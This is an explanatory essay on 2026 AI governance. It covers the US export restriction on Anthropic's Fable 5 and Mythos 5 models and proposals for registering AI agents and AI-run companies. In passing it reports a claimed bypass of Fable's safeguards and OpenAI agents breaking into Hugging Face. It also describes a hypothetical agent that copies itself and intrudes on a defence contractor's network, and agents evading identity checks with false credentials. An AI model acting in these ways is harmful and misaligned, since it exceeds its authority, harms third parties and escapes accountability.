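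Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards against misuse. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence for any export of either model. The requirement also covered use by any foreign national, including people living in the United States on temporary visas and Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

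Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could yield a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that if the government applied this standard across the industry, new releases would essentially stop.

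Commerce relaxed the requirement on June 26 with a second letter, which let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. The letter did not mention Fable 5. On June 30, 18 days after the restriction began, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

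### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public comment that usually precedes a federal rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows Commerce to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

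The second ground fits the letter poorly because it concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners from all countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

Most of the dispute is about the word "export". A Fable user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

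The government has two possible answers. The first is that letting foreigners use the model amounts to letting them take some of the technology, because they can distil it by sending it huge numbers of questions and training a new model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the regulations do not treat sharing compiled software with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The second is that some replies are themselves controlled technology, for instance if they contain what someone needs to build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein thinks this arguable. But it would justify blocking those replies, and would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which the two sides disputed.

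Legion, a customer and legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive struck down. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

### Discretion without criteria

Anthropic said the June 12 letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company therefore could not have known in advance what would trigger a licence requirement, and it had no published standard to meet afterwards. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review of Commerce's decision and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

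Without criteria, outsiders also can't tell a sound decision from a vindictive one. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the new restriction. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Fable may have been more dangerous than those models, and a published test applied to all of them would have shown whether it was.

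The episode showed that discretion can help or hurt any competitor, since Anthropic's rivals kept selling their models while its best ones were offline. Anthropic was one of the largest AI companies, so this was not a case of a licence protecting established firms from a newcomer. It could still offer its older models, but a start-up with a single product would have lost all its sales for 18 days, without knowing when they would resume.

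HSF Kramer advises other companies that cooperating with officials may work better than suing them. That is probably good advice, and it favours firms that already know the officials. It also makes the voluntary scheme look less voluntary. In late June OpenAI reportedly limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations, at the government's request.

The best defence of Commerce's order is that it had to act quickly. Ordinary rule-making can take most of a year, which would be too long to wait if Sacks was right about the danger. But urgency is a weaker explanation for Commerce's silence afterwards, because it could have published its reasons once the immediate risk had passed. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could still list the technical features that concern it, so that every developer knows what is allowed. Anthropic itself supports a government power to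 block unsafe releases, provided that a statute makes the process transparent and fair.

### Two bills in Congress

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would set up a Department of Energy programme to test advanced models. Developers who released models trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill has not become law.

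The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and set up a process for granting permission. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first.

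## Registering AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as buying goods or signing up for services, with little human direction. If an agent breaks a contract or damages property, the victim has to find a person or firm to sue, because the agent has no legal address and can't own anything. In October 2024, Hadfield pointed out in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* that a business has to register before it can trade, while an agent can start doing business anywhere, at any time.

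The obvious person to sue is the principal, the person or firm the agent acts for. But the principal may have started the agent months earlier without giving a name, and tracing the principal may cost more than the claim is worth. Hadfield also expects courts to struggle with liability, because they mostly hold people responsible for harm they should have foreseen, and an agent may do something its principal could not have anticipated. Registration helps only with the tracing, so legislators would still have to decide when a principal is liable.

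### The argument from company registration

People can routinely sue a company even when its owners are hard to find, because the company has filed an address for legal papers. Hadfield wants a similar system for AI agents that make transactions online. Each agent would have a registered identity and, at least at first, a person or firm legally responsible for it. In the 2026 restatement, Hadfield calls for public, durable and traceable identification.

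Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration, a duty like the one she proposed for buyers of AI models. The state could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the law or lacked required training. Nobody could then lawfully trade with the agent, so it would lose most of its commercial value. The power to revoke registration would make the register partly a licence, as the off-switch would for models.

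### The workshop design

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed design, drawn up at a workshop on August 8 and 9, 2026. Hadfield hosted the workshop with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs and where Leo Wu works. The 25 participants came from universities, AI companies, other industries, and standards and regulatory bodies. Shortly before the workshop, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators traced those agents to OpenAI, but a malicious operator could make its agents harder to trace.

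The design works as follows:

1. The agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to a principal and issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Like a car's number plate, the identifier means little to a stranger, but the registry can trace it to a person or firm. In identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that each business sees a different identifier, so two sellers can't easily combine their records of one customer.
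2. The registry also holds a profile of the agent. This lists the underlying model, the tests that the model or agent has been through, the firm that provides the agent, the principal, and what the agent has authority to do.
3. A business that meets the agent decides how much to check. It can ignore identity altogether, confirm that the identifier exists, or ask about particular parts of the profile. Riskier transactions call for more checks.
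4. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive data, including the principal's name, and release it only through legal process if the agent has caused harm.

This approach is less strict than Hadfield's 2024 proposal, which would require everyone to check and the responsible person to be disclosed in every transaction. It also lacks a penalty such as revocation, though revocation would have little effect if businesses were free not to check.

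### An unpaid order

Suppose an agent orders 40 office chairs for $12,000 from a small furniture maker, with payment due in 30 days. The maker's software requests the agent's identifier, and the registry confirms it is genuine. If the agent had paid in advance, the maker might have stopped there or not checked at all. Because the maker is giving credit, it also asks about the agent's authority. The agent's profile shows a spending limit of $15,000, so the maker saves the registry's reply and ships the chairs without learning who the principal is.

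Thirty days later, nobody has paid and the agent no longer answers messages. The maker's lawyer files a claim against an unnamed defendant, which many American courts allow, and asks the judge for a subpoena ordering the registry to identify the principal. The registry names a design firm. The lawyer adds the firm to the claim and serves the papers at its registered address. The claim then proceeds as an ordinary debt case.

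The firm might argue that it never wanted the chairs, but that will be difficult because it authorised the agent to spend up to $15,000. Having no money would protect the firm better, since the maker could identify and sue it but still not get paid. The procedure would also be of little use for a $300 order, because the lawyer would cost more than the debt.

### Private registries and strangers

Hadfield and her two co-authors write that the design needs no new legislation or government body, since companies could start by adopting technical standards that mostly exist already. In her 2026 article, Hadfield is less optimistic about private registries. She argues that they can manage relations only among their own members and the parties to a transaction, and that claims by third parties need a public register.

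Suppose an agent steers a delivery robot into a cyclist. If the agent belongs to a private registry and the robot displays an identifier, a court could order the registry to name the principal, as it did for the furniture maker. But a private registry can't make the principal register, and the cyclist never had a chance to refuse to deal with an unregistered agent. If the registry's members have promised each other to cover losses, the cyclist probably can't enforce that promise.

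*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives further reasons why voluntary registration will fall short. Some agents will present false credentials. Money launderers and sellers of illegal goods prefer customers they can't identify, and many honest businesses would rather not pay for checks that might lose them a sale. The paper therefore argues for a law requiring agents that take economically significant actions to register, and businesses to verify them. A business that didn't check might share liability for any harm the agent causes. A lighter version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and driving.

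Hadfield's 2026 article makes the stronger case, because the cyclist is not party to any agreement between buyer and seller and so needs the protection of law. The workshop design could still work well between a buyer and seller who both want it, and it would be a sensible way to test the technology before a legislature makes anything compulsory.

### Privacy, friction and agents that nobody registers

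A registry that answers queries about millions of agents could build a detailed record of what their principals buy and from whom. The pseudonyms hide this from sellers but not necessarily from the registry. Hadfield and colleagues want identifier systems to collect little data, with clear rules on who may use it.

Checking registration is hard because the seller first has to know that the customer is an agent. Arbel and colleagues say that people buying things for themselves would face no new identity checks, but an unregistered agent could then avoid the checks by posing as a human customer. Sellers could make every customer prove they are human, but this would inconvenience millions of people.

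The best compromise is probably to concentrate on a few risky activities. The workshop article suggests stricter checks for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. People already show identification to open a bank account, so an agent gains less there by pretending to be human.

An operator who means harm won't register, and an agent with no human principal might run on poorly monitored computers. Banks can hinder both by refusing unregistered agents, but they can turn to cryptocurrency, where nobody checks identity and payments are hard to reverse. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it. This would help restrain an agent acting on its own, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who gives that instruction, and users of open-weight models can remove the training.

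### Why agents are hard to count

An AI agent is much less stable than a company, which keeps its name until someone formally changes it or winds the company up. An operator can copy an agent instantly, split it into versions with different instructions, or merge it with another. The workshop participants wanted identifiers that work for agents whether they last 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A man asks an agent to speed up his home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to look at nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection. It is unclear whether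 the original and its copies should count as one agent or 18.

A seller who wants to be paid may not need to know how many copies of an agent exist. If every copy carries an identifier that leads to the same principal, the seller can sue that principal. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity, which connects each action to a human who may have to answer for it. Assigning responsibility is harder when agents working for different principals cooperate, because the registry has to show whose agent did what. Copying also weakens revocation, since a banned agent could be registered again within seconds unless the registry also bans its principal.

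"Thick" identity means telling the agents themselves apart by finding which groups of AI systems pursue the same stable goals. Arbel and colleagues want it because even a careful principal often can't predict or prevent what an agent does, so penalising the principal does little to prevent misbehaviour. They would rather penalise the agent by making its goals harder to reach, which requires the penalty to fall on the agent that misbehaved. If a court always punishes Anna when her identical twin Betty misbehaves, Betty has no reason to stop unless she cares about Anna.

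### The A-corp and Werbach's tiers

One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. A public registry would record its owners and the public half of a cryptographic key. An AI manager would hold the private half and issue limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100. A seller's computer could check a permission against the registry in milliseconds.

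This handles thin identity because any action signed with the company's key is legally the company's. A court doesn't have to count the agents inside the company, and the company can't escape a contract by blaming a rogue copy.

The argument for thick identity is more speculative. Agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager that hands its key to an agent with different goals risks losing these assets, so it should share control only with agents it trusts. Companies whose managers trust the wrong agents will run out of money, and the survivors should behave like single agents that have consistent goals and respond to fines and lawsuits. That may happen with long-lived businesses, but the argument is much less convincing for an agent that has one task to finish and no use for the company's assets afterwards, or for a single accident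 that costs far more than the company owns.

The A-corp's owners would normally have limited liability, so they could lose only what they had invested. If someone puts $5,000 into an A-corp and its agents cause $200,000 of damage, the victims might recover only $5,000. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital for its business, and they are open to removing the limit if it causes trouble. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu worry that people will use agents with legal personhood to offload liability.

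Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, deals with the money more directly, through three tiers of registration:

| Tier | What the agent needs or gets |
|---|---|
| Basic | A unique identifier that makes it visible to the legal system |
| Standard | A defined legal status, with legal protections as a reason to register |
| Full | A surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and a contract setting out how to resolve disputes |

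With full registration, the furniture maker could claim against the bond even if the design firm had no money. Werbach hopes the information in the registry will let insurers price the risk, so that the system grows without government mandates. But a registry can't grant limited liability by itself, so the standard tier would presumably have to rely on a statute or an existing type of company. Werbach would run the registry on a blockchain, but Arbel and colleagues think ordinary software is enough and consider the anonymity common on blockchains a drawback.

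### Whether agents need legal personhood

In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding agents to account. The law has long treated non-humans such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers as persons, but each acts through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace. Making an agent a legal person does not supply such a human, any assets, or a way to stop the agent.

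Rajagopalan tests five kinds of liability, including negligence and product liability, and finds that all of them fail when nobody can identify the agent's developer or deployer. She proposes a system that borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars. It would combine registration, identification and verification with proof that someone can pay damages, records covering the agent's whole lifetime, and a power to suspend the agent.

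The objection is strong against personhood by itself but weaker against the A-corp, which has identifiable owners and its own property. The two sides agree on most of the practical requirements, and a legislature could adopt those without deciding whether an agent is a person. Neither plan easily covers an agent that nobody admits to running, because no one would register it. A government can at most make it difficult for such an agent to open an account or rent a computer.

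### Argentina and Delaware

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on May 29, 2026 that would allow "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents, as part of a replacement for the 1972 companies law. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, also by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, reports that such a company would have to put "Automatizada" in its name, declare its automation in its charter and pay for harm its agents cause. But the bill would not create a digital registry of keys or require companies to disclose their ultimate owners, so a victim may not be able to tell which company's agent did the damage.

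The bill drew objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs when Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended it before a Senate committee in June (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). It then stalled until the governing party revived the committee debate in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*, La Nación). Specialists who addressed the committee that month disagreed about the bill (La Prensa, 2026, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*). It had not become law by early October.

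Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, is considering an "Artificial Intelligence Company", or AIC. An AI agent could use an AIC to sign contracts, own property and be sued, as part of a pilot that regulators would supervise (Stan, 2026, *Delaware AIC*). On October 26, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer asking for documents about the plan (TechSpot, 2026, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*). The AIC was still a proposal on November 19, when Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, called transparency a big open question.
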